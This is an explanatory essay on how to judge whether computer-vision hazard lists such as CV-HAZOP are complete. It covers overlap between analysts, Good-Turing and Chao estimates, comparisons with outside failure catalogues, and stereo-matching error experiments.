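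This estimate depends heavily on how one treats the partial matches. Ignoring them gives a total of roughly 260 with the same formula, and counting them as full matches gives roughly 150. An engineer comparing two lists of visual hazards would face the same problem. If one analyst writes that the air is less transparent than expected and another writes that it contains more particles than expected, they may both mean fog, or only one of them may.

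Both groups also missed problems the service already knew about. Earlier investigations had found that communication with other parts of the health service, especially family doctors, was one of the main dangers, but it was almost absent from both lists. The task diagram covered only work under the service's direct control, so it had no step that would have prompted either group to think of this. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle handling, although staff were taking blood.

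In this real analysis, both groups missed risks because they shared a diagram, even though their different members and methods made them more independent than three AIT authors working with one table. The estimate of 190 allows for risks that both groups missed by chance, but not for those they missed because of the diagram.

Separate diagrams wouldn't guarantee agreement either. Shebl, Franklin and Barber, UK hospital safety researchers, had two groups carry out a failure mode and effects analysis of the same process of care. Potts and colleagues report that the groups mapped the process similarly but had few risks in common, and rated the severity of those differently. AHRQ PSNet, a patient safety website run by a US government agency, also reports that the groups did not reach similar conclusions. The same researchers later had two hospital teams analyse the use of the antibiotics vancomycin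 and gentamicin, and applied four tests of validity (*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, 2012). Potts and colleagues cite this study as another case in which such analyses agreed poorly with other information about risks.

None of these studies is about cameras. Experts may agree more readily on the many visual hazards that follow from optics than on risks in a clinic, which depend on people and organisations. But the hazards in the "Algorithm" location are vaguer, and agreement on them could well be as poor as it was in the clinics.

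### One analyst at a time

A team can also use a second analyst as a reviewer. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) describes a version of HAZOP for robots that work close to people. It takes its parameters from diagrams in UML, a standard notation for describing software and other systems. One analyst goes through all the combinations of guidewords and parameters, a second person trained in the method revises the result, and experts on robots and on the application then discuss it. This takes less work than having three people do everything, and each of the three projects reported in the paper took less than half a person-month. But the reviewer starts from a finished table instead of searching separately, so there is no overlap between independent lists to use in estimating what is missing.

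Each of the three projects had a different analyst, and Guiochet considers the systems to have been of nearly the same complexity. For the diagrams that show messages passing between people and robot, the analysts found a meaning for 42%, 24% and 4% of the combinations they considered. The robots differed, so differences between the analysts can't explain the whole spread. But the highest and lowest figures both came from projects on mobile factory robots with an arm. This is some evidence that the share of filled cells, which Zendel and colleagues published for CV-HAZOP, depends on the analyst as well as the system.

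The project with the fewest meaningful combinations ended with the most hazards, 28, compared with 21 and 16 in the other two. Guiochet found that several guidewords often led to the same hazard. He notes that analysts may read the same guideword differently, but he thinks this doesn't matter as long as someone identifies the hazard.

The argument also applies to CV-HAZOP. Suppose one contributor finds fog under "Transparency" and "Less", and another finds it under "Particles" and "More". They have found the same hazard in different cells, so measuring overlap cell by cell would understate their agreement and make the estimated total too high. The table's redundancy also means that a hazard missed through a careless reading of one combination may still be found under another. Even so, Guiochet holds that no single technique finds all hazards.

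### How someone could measure the overlap for CV-HAZOP

If the AIT contributors kept their separate notes, someone could still calculate the overlap. They would have to group the entries by hazard, have two people match them independently, and report how the result changes when partial matches count as full matches or not at all. They should also calculate the overlap for each pair of contributors and for each location. If it were low for "Algorithm" and high for "Medium", testers would know that the list needs more work on "Algorithm".

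A new team would provide stronger evidence if it built its own model of how a vision system works, without looking at the seven locations or the 52 parameters, and then derived hazards from that model. This would test model completeness, which overlap within the AIT team can't do. At the original pace, a table of 88 combinations, a tenth of the size of CV-HAZOP's, would take about five weeks. That would be enough for a rough comparison if the team chose its combinations at random and compared the results with the whole AIT list.

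The new team should include people who know cameras from other work, such as astronomers, film camera operators or technicians who service traffic cameras. Their lists would probably overlap less with the AIT list than lists from three more computer vision researchers would. The smaller overlap would raise the estimated total, perhaps by too much, as in the example of the optics and software experts. But the new team's purpose would be to find the missing hazards, and specialists from other fields are more likely to know some.

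### Language models as analysts

A language model could also serve as the second analyst. It could write entries for all 884 combinations in a small fraction of the year the experts needed. An engineer could then compare its list with theirs and put the overlap into the formula.

But a large overlap would be weak evidence that the experts' list was complete. CV-HAZOP has been public since 2015, so a model trained on web text may have learned from it, and the engineer would then partly be comparing the list with itself. Even a model that had never seen the list would have learned from what people write about cameras, and people write about glare far more often than about flashes that fire too late. The hazards that are easy for the model to find are therefore probably the same ones that are easy for experts, and in that situation the formula gives too low a total. A second list from the same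 model would be even less independent. Two models from different companies might be better, but they probably learned from many of the same pages.

A model's additional entries could be more useful than its agreement. It doesn't get tired, so it can generate a fifth or a tenth meaning for "As well as" applied to texture, where a person might have stopped at one. Many of these would be implausible or repetitive, and an expert would have to sort them. The remaining entries would be specific hazards to check, like those from the rival contractor in the defence project.

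Engineers could measure how independent a model is of the experts by using an unpublished hazard list, such as a manufacturer's list for a new camera, with a record of which experts found each hazard. They would give the model only the system description and the guidewords, then compare how often it found the hazards that every expert had found with how often it found those that only one expert had found. If it found 90% of the common ones and 10% of the rare ones, it would be repeating the experts' strengths and weaknesses. If the two rates were close, it would be searching where the experts had not, and its agreement with them would be stronger evidence.

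## What does it mean when new entries stop appearing?

Hazard analyses produce fewer new entries as they go on. The first analyst lists many hazards, the second adds some that the first overlooked, and after a few sessions nearly every remark repeats something on the list. Many teams would conclude that few hazards remain. They could draw the same conclusion if they applied a list made for stereo vision to a program that finds pedestrians and hardly any new hazards turned up.

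This saturation argument doesn't require a rival list, but it does require a log of every report, including repeats, not just a finished list with one line per hazard. For each report, the log should give the analyst, the session, the combination that prompted it and the hazard it refers to.

As an invented example, suppose a team holds eight sessions and logs 50 reports in each:

| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
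|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New hazards | 31 | 15 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Hazards on the list | 31 | 46 | 55 | 61 | 66 | 70 | 73 | 76 |

After 400 reports, the list has 76 hazards. Of these, 20 appear in one report, 10 in two, and 46 in three or more.

### The chance that the next report is new

Alan Turing devised a way to estimate the unseen share during his wartime codebreaking, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is:

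unseen share ≈ hazards with exactly one report / all reports

Here, the estimated chance that the next report names a new hazard is 20 / 400, or 5%. If one report were removed from the log, its hazard would disappear from the list only if no other report named it, which is true of 20 of the 400 reports. Each of those 20 would have been new to a team that had only the other 399. The next report should therefore be new about as often, provided it comes from the same kind of session.

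With these figures, the usual approximation gives a range of about 2% to 8% for the estimate. The team should expect two or three new hazards in a ninth session, close to the three it found in the eighth.

The 5% applies to what analysts say in sessions, but a car on the road meets hazards at quite different rates. Analysts may seldom think of buses with photographs of people on them, which a car in some cities could meet every day. To estimate the unseen share for driving, a team would need a log of hazards that cars had encountered. Estimating an accident rate from that would require further assumptions.

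### How many hazards are missing

The unseen share is a probability, so it doesn't tell the team how many hazards are missing. The statistician Anne Chao found a lower bound for that number:

missing hazards ≥ (hazards with one report)² / (2 × hazards with two reports)

In the example, this is 20² / (2 × 10) = 20.

If reports arrive independently and a particular hazard is expected to receive λ of them over the whole log, its chance of receiving none is about e^(−λ), of receiving one about λe^(−λ), and of receiving two about ½λ²e^(−λ). Adding these chances up over all hazards gives E₀, E₁ and E₂, the expected numbers of hazards with no reports, one report and two reports. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, E₁² ≤ 2E₀E₂. Dividing by 2E₂ gives Chao's bound, E₀ ≥ E₁²/(2E₂).

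The bound is exact only if every hazard has the same λ, which is never true of camera hazards, since some are much easier to think of than others. The difference can be enormous. The log above could easily have come from a system with 410 hazards of three kinds:

| Hazards | How many | Chance that a report names a particular one | On the list after 400 reports | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to think of | 20 | 1 in 32 | 20 | 0 |
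| Harder | 45 | 1 in 133 | 43 | 2 |
| Very hard | 345 | 1 in 10,000 | 13 | 332 |

On average, such a system produces about 20 hazards with one report and 10 with two, as in the log. The Good-Turing estimate of 5% is also correct for it. But 334 hazards are missing, while Chao's lower bound is only 20. Another 400 reports would lengthen the list from 76 hazards to about 91, and the list would look more complete after each session because fewer new hazards would appear.

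A small unseen share could therefore be spread across hundreds of rare hazards, any of which may be severe. The formulas don't account for severity, but a team can partly correct this by rating the severity of each hazard in the log. If six of the 20 hazards reported only once are severe, the chance that the next report describes a new, severe hazard is about 6 / 400, or 1.5%. The number of severe hazards that make up that 1.5% is still unknown.

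### What the CV-HAZOP papers record

Nobody can do these calculations for CV-HAZOP from the published papers. Zendel and colleagues report 947 unique entries, but not how often contributors proposed each one or in what order. Both formulas need the repeats, which the team removed as duplicates. The papers on the later stereo checklist don't record who proposed what either.

A count of new entries per week would not have helped much. The 947 entries average about 18 a week over the year, but each contributor presumably moved on every week to combinations they had not yet examined. There was therefore no reason for the rate to fall until no combinations were left in the table, which is when new entries stopped.

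A real test would compare the entries found by contributors who worked on the same combinations. Suppose the first contributor had found 600 of the 947 entries, the second had added 250 and the third 97. Each later contributor would have added about 40% as many as the one before, so a fourth might have added another 40 or so. If the third had instead added 240, the team would have had good reason to look for a fourth and a fifth. The contributors' original notes, if kept, would be enough for this comparison.

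### Did the list grow from 947 entries to 1,470?

The published size of CV-HAZOP has changed over the years. If the team or its readers found 523 more hazards after 2015, the original list was far from saturated, since that would be growth of 55%. These are the figures:

| Source | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Zendel and colleagues, 2015 | "unique and meaningful" entries | 947 |
| Journal version, 2017, reprinted by Zendel | the same, beside identifiers as high as 1350 | 947 |
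| Slides by Murschitz, 2018 | potential weaknesses | about 1,500 |
| Abstract of the thesis by Zendel, 2023 | entries | over 1,000 |
| Main text of the same thesis | entries online | 1,470 |

Most of the difference probably comes from counting different things. The checklist's lines are numbered from 0, and the entry about incomplete models is number 1350 in the journal version, so by 2017 the numbering included at least 1,351 lines. That accounts for 404 of the 523 additional entries. The remaining 119 could be later additions or the rest of the "Algorithm" location, which comes last in the numbering.

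Both versions of the paper report that the experts considered 947 entries meaningful, which suggests that the sheet also contained lines they did not consider meaningful. The annotated copy of the checklist has such lines, including those marked "MISSING". This weakens the objection that the list may have grown between 2015 and 2017 while the paper repeated the old total.

The guidewords explain how so many lines could arise. Zendel and colleagues count pairs such as "Close / Remote" as one guideword, but the checklist gives each word its own lines. Splitting the five pairs turns 17 guidewords into 22, and 52 parameters times 22 words makes 1,144 combinations. Listing just one meaning for each combination would already take more than 947 lines.

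The 2017 stereo study set aside most of the hazards related to time and kept about 750 entries. Five of the 17 guidewords concern time. If entries were spread evenly over the guidewords, removing all five would leave about 670 of 947 entries, or about 1,040 of 1,470. Since 750 is much closer to 670, the study probably still started from roughly 947 usable entries.

The list doesn't seem to have grown since 2018 either, because "about 1,500" is a natural way to round 1,470. In their ERCIM News article, Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger had invited everyone to contribute improvements, which AIT would moderate. The list could be saturated, or people could simply not be adding to it. The website for the WildDash driving images had over 2,100 registered users by April 2023, according to Zendel, but they came for images and a ranking of algorithms. To extend the list, a user would have had to notice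 a hazard, check that it wasn't among the roughly 1,500 entries, and write to AIT. Without knowing how many people looked and how many suggestions they sent, we can't treat the unchanged length as evidence of saturation.

### What the stereo study changed

In *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues gave each of the 117 entries in the shorter stereo checklist the identifier of a line in the general list. By that count, they added no hazards. But their *Supplemental Material* (2017) prints the old wording beside the new, and some of the hazards are clearly different.

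Entry 63 originally covered a light source that moves faster than expected, stays in one place too briefly and gives too little light. The stereo checklist uses the same number for a largely unrelated hazard, in which a long, thin lamp such as a neon tube leaves an unusually long overexposed area in the image. Entry 245 originally concerned particles larger than the wavelength of light, and it only referred the reader to other lines for the resulting hazard. In the stereo checklist, it covers a cloud of pollen or small leaves that obscures the scene.

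Other changes made a vague entry specific. Entry 12 covered several light sources in a regular arrangement, with consequences that "depend on combined" parameters. The new version describes a row of lamps along an epipolar line, the line in the second image on which a stereo program searches for the match to a point in the first. The program can easily match a lamp in one image with its neighbour in the other. An engineer could have got this from the old entry only by working out the hazard again.

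The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of what a team has learned or whether its list is saturated. The stereo team recorded new hazards while its list shrank from about 750 entries to 117. Zendel and colleagues also found that such a list needs revising after its first use, partly to remove more redundancy.

The same paper does contain figures that suit the Good-Turing estimate, although they concern test images and not the list itself. The analysts searched five groups of stereo datasets for the 117 hazards. They found 16 hazards each in HCI, Freiburg and Sintel, and 14 each in KITTI and Middlebury. That makes 76 finds, but only 48 different hazards. From these totals, between 20 and 41 of the 48 must have occurred in just one of the five. (The supplement lists the hazards for each dataset, so a reader could work out the exact number.)

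Dividing by 76 gives an unseen share of 26% to 54%. This estimate is rough because there are only five datasets and a hazard is counted only once in each. Still, the datasets were far from saturated, since a quarter to a half of the listed hazards found in a sixth dataset of the same kind would probably be absent from the first five.

The method can also be checked against a known answer here, because the analysts had the whole checklist and knew that 50 of its entries occurred in none of the datasets. If 20 hazards had occurred in one dataset and 28 in two, which fits the totals, Chao's lower bound on the number of unseen hazards would be 20² / (2 × 28), or about seven. Some of the 50, such as a cleanly cracked lens or a camera that delivers a negative image, could hardly have occurred, because people who publish datasets tend to throw such pictures away. A hazard that the collection process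 always removes leaves no trace in the counts, however long the collection continues.

### Reasons why new entries stop too early

New entries can stop appearing because the analysts are tired. If they only work more slowly, the number of reports per session will drop, and the team can allow for that. The problem is worse if they keep up the pace by repeating familiar hazards, because the number of reports then stays at 50 while the number of new hazards falls, as it would in true saturation. To check for this, a team could have rested analysts redo a location it finished long ago, without access to the old entries. It should also vary the order of the locations between analysts. If everyone works from the light source to the algorithm, they will all be most tired at the algorithm, where the entries are already vaguest.

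A fixed form can also stop new entries from appearing, even when nobody is tired. The CV-HAZOP team probably would not have found the wrongly labelled training images that Qi and colleagues found with their method, even in a hundred more sessions with its own table. The estimated unseen share would have approached zero, which would have been accurate only for hazards that the table can prompt.

How a team merges duplicates also changes the result. Entries 481 and 482 of the stereo checklist both describe an object with a large spot of glare. In one, the glare hides different parts of the object in the left and right images, and in the other it hides the same part. Only a strict analyst would keep them separate.

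If someone merges ten of the 20 hazards with one report in the eight-session log into five pairs, the log then has ten hazards with one report and 15 with two. The unseen share falls from 5% to 2.5%, and Chao's bound falls from 20 to about three, although nobody has learned anything new about cameras. Teams should therefore publish results for both strict and loose matching, as in comparisons between two analysts.

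A team whose members never change will stop finding new hazards before it has found them all. Suppose one member knows about polarised light and mentions the same polarisation hazard in all eight sessions. That hazard then has eight reports in the log and looks like common knowledge, even though no other member has thought of it. The team can avoid this error by counting how many people reported each hazard instead of how many times it was reported.

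New team members help more if they don't start from the existing list. Katrin Honauer of Heidelberg University and Gustavo Fernández Domínguez of AIT, who were not authors of the 2015 paper, joined the stereo study. But the team derived its checklist from the general one, so the newcomers' work tested the wording better than it tested for missing entries.

New applications can also reveal gaps. When AIT researchers turned to semantic segmentation, their ten hazard groups included "intra-class variations", meaning that objects of the same class can look very different. An oddly shaped lorry is a problem for a program that must label it as a lorry, but much less of one for a stereo program, which only needs to match points on its surface. A team that had worked only on stereo vision could have stopped finding new entries without anyone mentioning odd lorries.

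### When to stop collecting driving scenes

Similarly, engineers who record traffic sort scenes into types, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, and want to know when they have seen every type. Probability theorists call this the coupon collector's problem, after people who try to complete a set of coupons by buying packets at random.

If there are 100 equally common types, a team needs about 519 scenes on average to see them all. The first 90 types take about 226 scenes and the last ten take about 293. To be 95% sure of having every type, the team needs roughly 750 scenes. A long wait for the next new type therefore doesn't mean the list is complete.

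Real types are not equally common. If one of them occurs in one scene in 10,000, the team needs about 30,000 scenes for a 95% chance of seeing it once. The calculation also requires the number of types in advance, which a team testing completeness doesn't know.

A simpler stopping rule is to wait for a long run of scenes without a new type. If 500 random scenes contain no new type, then unseen types occur in less than about 0.6% of scenes (3 / 500), with 95% confidence. That could still be 60 types that each occur once in 10,000 scenes. The 0.6% limit is also too low if the team watches the count and stops at the first such run, because it selected those scenes for having no new types. To avoid this, the team can decide to stop, then record another 500 scenes and use only those for the calculation.

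The WildDash team used a different rule, according to slides by Murschitz, and aimed for more than 15 images for each of its ten hazard groups at each level of severity. If heavy snow or fog appeared in one random image in a thousand, the researchers would have had to go through about 16,000 images to find 16, so they searched public internet sources for suitable images instead. This is a sensible way to measure the effect of known hazards, but it can't reveal a hazard group missing from the list. The images also can't be used to estimate an unseen share, because the researchers chose how many images with fog to include.

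All of these rules fail if the team has to put every scene into an existing type. A van with a life-size photograph of a pedestrian on its side would count as "van ahead", and the collection would look complete. The team needs a category for scenes that fit no existing type, and people willing to use it. Even then, they would have to record about 30,000 new scenes without putting any in that category to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one scene in 10,000 belongs there.

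## What does a check against the computer vision literature add?

Anyone can take a published collection of known failure conditions from the computer vision literature and count how many are on the hazard list, whereas an outsider would need the AIT team's notes to repeat the comparisons between analysts or sessions for CV-HAZOP. A condition that matters in the ODD but isn't on the list is a definite gap, whatever the overall count.

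### How to carry out the check

The checker chooses the outside collection and copies out all its items before comparing anything, because choosing it afterwards or dropping awkward items can easily produce a collection that suits the hazard list. The collection should come from people who had no part in writing the list, and its scope should overlap with the list's.

Next, the checker defines what counts as a match. In one workable scheme, a match is clean if the entry and the outside item describe the same cause and the same kind of change in the picture. It is loose if only the cause or only the change agrees, or if the entry is so general that it includes the item without describing it. Everything else is unmatched. The checker should also decide whether one entry may match several items, because a few very broad entries could otherwise match most of the collection.

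At least two people who didn't write the list should then do the matching separately. Like later testers, they will have only the wording to go on, whereas an author remembers what an entry was supposed to mean and will read that into it.

Finally, the checker reports every unmatched item and the share matched:

share matched = outside items with a match / all outside items

This share is best reported both with and without the loose matches. The arithmetic is the same as for the tagged animals, with a publication in place of the second analyst, so the share is a fair estimate of completeness only if the outside items are a representative sample of the hazards that matter.

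### What the AIT team took from the literature

Zendel and colleagues used the literature mainly to build their model. Besides the rendering equation, they drew on information theory, which treats communication as a signal that picks up noise between a transmitter and a receiver. They also used the sampling theorem, which states how finely a sensor must measure a pattern to record it faithfully.

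Entry 458 directly applies the sampling theorem. In it, an object's texture is too fine for the sensor to resolve, so both stereo cameras record false patterns, known as moiré. The two patterns differ, and a program that tries to match them computes wrong depths. The list would probably do well if checked against a textbook on sampling, but that would show little because the team started from the same theory.

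The 2015 paper also cites known weaknesses in computer vision, but most of them concern test data. For example, some image collections show objects in typical poses with little clutter. Torralba and Efros trained programs to recognise which dataset a picture came from. These findings are good reasons to want a hazard list, but they suggest few items for it. Clutter is an exception, since entry 539 describes a scene crowded with different objects at different distances.

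None of the five steps in the 2015 procedure is a literature search, and Zendel and colleagues don't report comparing their list item by item with an outside one in that paper. They had no obvious list to compare it with, because they knew of no published work that identified risks for a whole vision system at such a general level. Other researchers have since published lists for parts of a vision system.

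### Fourteen ways for a lens to fail

Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, described 26 ways a car's front camera can fail. They applied failure modes and effects analysis to the lens, the camera body, the colour filter, the image sensor and the processor that turns raw data into a finished picture. They then reviewed the literature to make sure they hadn't missed any relevant failures. Their list doesn't show which failures came from the review, so we can't tell from it how much the literature added to the systematic analysis.

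Fourteen of the 26 failures affect the lens. The table compares them with entries 0 to 922 of the 2017 stereo checklist, which cover light sources, the medium, objects and part of the camera's optics. A failure without a clean match here could still have one among the later entries, which include the camera's electronics.

| Lens failure | Closest entry | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt on the lens | 916: dust or dried mud on a lens | Clean |
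| Broken lens | 921: a clean crack through the centre of the lens | Clean |
| Flare | 46: reflections of the optics, visible together with the light that causes them | Clean |
| Raindrops on the lens | 916, or 244: falling raindrops that look like objects | Loose |
| Condensation | 916 | Loose |
| Ice | 916 | Loose |
| Sand | 916 | Loose |
| Picture out of focus | 883 and 898: objects too near or too far to be in focus | Loose |
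| Broken vibration reduction | 904: motion blur | Loose |
| Shutter or iris fault, with a picture anywhere from black to white | 0: a scene with almost no light | Loose |
| Wind moves the lens and shifts or cuts the picture | 892: the two cameras have moved slightly relative to each other | Loose |
| Water in the lens | None | Unmatched |
| Heat | None | Unmatched |
| Salt water | None | Unmatched |

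Searching for keywords would have given the wrong entry for flare. The word appears in entry 922, where light leaks in through the side of the lens body from a source outside the picture. Ceccarelli and Secci use the word for the coloured spots that appear when the sun or another light reflects off the glass elements of the lens. Entry 46 describes this, but a matcher needs to know some optics to recognise it.

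Rain could mislead a matcher in the same way. Entry 244 concerns raindrops in the air, which a program may mistake for parts of the scene. Ceccarelli and Secci describe raindrops on the lens, which leave small spots in the picture and can remain after the rain has stopped.

The general wording of entry 916, "part of optics are less transparent than expected", covers condensation, ice and drops on the lens. However, its wording for stereo vision mentions only dust or dried mud. A tester who followed the stereo vision wording would test with a dirty lens and mark the hazard as covered, and the test set might never include an iced lens.

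The three unmatched failures are water in the lens, heat and salt water. When water gets into the lens, the camera most likely delivers no picture or an empty one, so a match would probably be among the entries for the electronics. Ceccarelli and Secci say that heat and salt water may change the picture in many ways, and refer to all the other failures. Because these two items describe no particular picture, a strict matcher can't match them, but a lenient one could match them with almost anything.

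Of the 14 failures, 3 (21%) have clean matches. Including loose matches raises the count to 11 (79%). Even if the 14 failures were a random sample of lens hazards, 11 matches would be compatible with a true share between about 52% and 92%.

The result also depends on what counts as one item. When Ceccarelli and Secci later simulated the failures on real images, they left out water because it gives no picture, heat, salt water and sand because they have no single effect, and wind because they considered it very rare. They treated broken vibration reduction as ordinary blur. That leaves eight lens failures. Three of them (38%) match cleanly, and if loose matches count, the share rises to 100% with the same hazard list.

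Some of the AIT team's entries have no counterpart among the 26 failures. Ceccarelli and Secci mention that the camera body protects the sensor from light, but they don't list a light leak (entry 922) or a lens hood that blocks the corners of the picture (entry 918). Their list has gaps even after a systematic analysis and a literature review, so a full match with it would not have shown that CV-HAZOP was complete.

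The loose matches are more useful than the percentages because they give whoever maintains the stereo checklist three conditions to consider (ice, condensation and drops on the lens), each of which needs its own test image.

### When a match is cheap

Five of the eleven matches rely on entry 916, and only one of those five is a clean match. A broader entry would have matched more, just as "Models are incomplete" matches mistakes by learned networks. A team could raise its share of matches by adding "something on the lens" to its list, but that would not help a tester decide what to photograph.

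A checker can test how easily loose matches occur. Before the matching begins, someone deletes ten specific hazards and any duplicates of them from a copy of the list, then adds those ten to the outside collection. If the matchers still find a loose match for nine of them, a loose match is almost no evidence that a hazard is on the list. If they find one for only two, a high share of matches is stronger evidence that the list covers the outside hazards.

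### Catalogues of concerns about learned models

Lists of camera failures can't show whether the hazard list covers the weaknesses of a learned network. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, describe a way to build a safety case around such weaknesses. Examples are inaccurate data labels, data drift (conditions in operation move away from those in the training data) and lack of robustness (poor performance under adverse conditions). They recommend starting with concerns from the literature, removing those that don't apply, and adding new ones as they are found. The AIT team instead started with a model and derived hazards from it.

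Nearly every entry in CV-HAZOP is an example of lack of robustness, so finding a match for that concern is easy and provides no useful information. Inaccurate labels have no specific match because CV-HAZOP's model doesn't include the training data. Data drift is a change over time, which no single test image can show.

Schnitzer and colleagues break broad concerns down until they can be measured. In their case study of a driverless regional train, for example, lack of robustness includes the effects of fog and heavy rain. Fog clearly matches entry 183, and heavy rain at least loosely matches entry 244. A checker should break down the outside items in the same way before matching them to entries.

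Padusinski, Steinhauser and colleagues (2024), in *The Machine Vision Iceberg Explained*, drew on a less usual source, the psychology of human perception. They collected seven disorders of object recognition in people and looked for similar failures in neural networks. In one example, a program classifies the print on a T-shirt as a traffic sign, which matches the checklist row that also fits the photograph on the van. In another, the program detects an arm sticking out but not the person, which fits the general wording of entry 321, where only part of an object is visible.

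Two of their other examples are much harder to match. One program recognises people in front of buildings but not in front of a park, and another fails to recognise people shorter than 1.70 metres. Neither a park nor a short person is unexpected, so the guidewords are unlikely to prompt either. Both failures come from a difference between the scene and the network's training images, so an analyst who considers only the scene has no reason to list them.

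The share matched also depends on the choice of catalogue. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026), Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner note that researchers have proposed several classifications of neural network limitations but share no common one. They use five limitations: lack of generalisation, efficiency, explainability, plausibility and robustness. Lack of explainability means people can't follow how the network reaches its output. No test image could show this, so counting it would lower the share matched without pointing to a missing visual hazard.

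Their specific threats are better items for a check. In one, a sticker on a vehicle makes the network detect an empty road. The row that fits the photograph on the van doesn't fit this threat, because the program detects an object that isn't there in the van case and misses a real one here.

### Shared authors and shared omissions

A check against the literature is weak if the same people wrote the list and the literature. The references in the 2015 paper include the stereo program by two contributors, Humenberger and Zinner, and a paper on errors in stereo reference data that Honauer co-wrote before she joined the stereo study. Comparing the stereo checklist with publications like these would partly mean checking the contributors' work against their own earlier work.

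The outside catalogues are also less independent of one another than they look. Padusinski and Pavlitska both work at the FZI research centre in Karlsruhe. Schnitzer and colleagues build on two earlier compilations, and Pavlitska and colleagues take their five limitations from an existing classification. If two catalogues both include robustness, both may have taken it from the same earlier paper. A checker should therefore trace each item to its origin before counting it twice.

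People working independently can still leave out the same things, because the literature covers only what researchers chose to study. Ceccarelli and Secci left heat and salt water out of their experiments because the effects were too varied to simulate as one failure. That was reasonable, but a list of failure conditions drawn from experimental results alone would have missed both. Pavlitska and colleagues say that researchers have considered the risks from a lack of robustness or explainability more often than those from a lack of plausibility, as when a network reports a pedestrian floating in mid-air. Accident reports omit different things, because they include only what went badly wrong.

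Reflections are another example. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of thirty camera noise factors, influences that degrade the picture, which Li and colleagues drew up from practical experience and expert consultation. The list leaves out surface reflections that create ghost objects because it concentrates on regular kinds of degradation. The AIT team has several entries on these reflections. In entry 688, for example, a mirror image appears in only one of the two cameras and a program counts it as a second object. If the team had forgotten reflections, a check against the noise factors would not have revealed the omission.

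### Combining noise factors into situations

Shahbeigi and colleagues propose combining noise factors with situation coverage, a method in which testers divide the conditions of use into a grid and check how much of the grid their tests cover. They use the grid to derive safety requirements.

In the first stage, experts choose the factors that matter for the task and give each a few states. A lens scratch, for example, can be insignificant, tolerable or bad enough to impair object detection. The experts also record which factors tend to occur together, such as scratches and obstructions on the lens. The published table has 22 factors in five groups: manufacturing variation, change over time, usage, environment, and interaction with other systems in the car.

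The second stage combines the states within each group. The six usage factors have 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 144 combinations, of which 108 remain after the researchers remove the inconsistent ones. The other groups add 72, 36, 12 and 24 rows, for a total of 252.

In the third stage, each row becomes a condition attached to a requirement. The example given is that a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify the pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct positions, under the conditions in a given row.

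This improves on considering one deviation at a time, because the grid includes combinations that nobody had to think of. But the five grids combine factors only within a group. A scratched lens is in the usage group and low light is in the environment group, so no row contains both, although a scratch may well do more harm at night. A single grid for all five groups would have 72 × 36 × 108 × 12 × 24 rows, or about 81 million. Shahbeigi and colleagues recognise this problem and plan to develop ways to choose the most critical rows.

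They describe their work as an initial step towards assessing whether a set of robustness requirements is complete. They say the rows together should span the whole intended operating context, but they give no measure of how close a set comes to this. The expert consultation in the paper also only illustrates how the process would work, so nobody has yet shown that experts would choose the right factors.

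The grid can cover every combination of the factors in the table but, like a HAZOP table, it doesn't show what was left out. For example, the environment group consists of sensor saturation, extreme temperature and low illumination, and none of the 22 factors is fog. Fog degrades the picture, though it arguably belongs to the scene and not to the camera. Adding it with two states would double the environment grid from 12 rows to 24. A checker who used CV-HAZOP as the outside list would notice the omission at entry 183.

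## Do the listed hazards account for the errors seen on test images?

A program's mistakes on test images are evidence that doesn't depend on what analysts thought of or what researchers chose to publish. The AIT team used such mistakes to check its list, testing whether stereo vision programs make more errors where a listed hazard is visible. But completeness depends on whether the errors that occur have a cause on the list.

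### What the stereo experiment measured

The journal version of the CV-HAZOP paper, reprinted by Zendel, gives the full results. The team searched KITTI and both the 2006 and 2014 sets of Middlebury indoor scenes for the 289 hazards on its stereo list. Evaluators outlined each hazard they found, making 236 outlines in 98 of the 243 image pairs.

Six stereo programs then processed the images. The team counted a pixel as wrong if the program gave no value for it, or if the shift it computed between the two cameras' images was off by two pixels or more. They compared the share of wrong pixels in four areas:

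- the outlined area
- a box of the same size with the same centre
- boxes of the same size at 100 random positions
- the whole image, except for a strip at the left edge

The random boxes were a control, because small areas might have had unusual error rates whatever they contained. The programs did about as well in the random boxes as in the whole images, but worse in the boxes around hazards and worse still within the hazards' exact outlines.

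The table lists each program under the team's abbreviation and shows its error rate in the outlined areas divided by its error rate in the whole images. The last column gives the result of a significance test.

| Program | Middlebury 2006 | Middlebury 2014 | KITTI | z, all three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.17 | 4.79 |
| CEN | 1.89 | 1.58 | 1.69 | 5.95 |
| SGBM | 1.95 | 1.67 | 1.86 | 4.89 |
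| CVF | 1.55 | 1.76 | 1.28 | 2.19 |
| PM | 1.49 | 1.65 | 2.31 | 4.03 |
| SCAA | 1.15 | 1.97 | 1.07 | 0.87 |

All 18 ratios are above 1. The significance test, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, takes the difference between the two error rates in each image pair, ranks the differences by size, gives each rank the sign of its difference, and adds them up. If hazards made no difference, the positive and negative ranks would roughly cancel. The z value is the number of standard deviations between the sum and zero, and chance alone produces a value beyond 1.96 in either direction about 5% of the time. With the results of all six programs pooled, z was 9.64.

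### How far to trust the result

The pooled figure overstates the evidence, because the six programs processed the same images and probably failed on many of the same ones. But even the average of the six separate values, 3.8, is well above 1.96.

SCAA is the exception, with the highest ratio on the 2014 Middlebury scenes but a z value of only 0.87. One possible reason is that a few images with very large errors can raise an average a lot, while the test uses only their ranks. The team also observed that older and faster programs tended to show the clearest effect. If newer programs handle a hazard better, an entry correct for the programs of 2015 may matter less for later ones.

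The random boxes are also a fairly weak control, because the computer vision experts who drew the outlines could probably have pointed to difficult areas without any list. A stronger control would be areas that other experts mark as difficult without seeing the list. If programs did equally badly there, the experiment would mainly have measured the experts' skill at spotting difficult areas.

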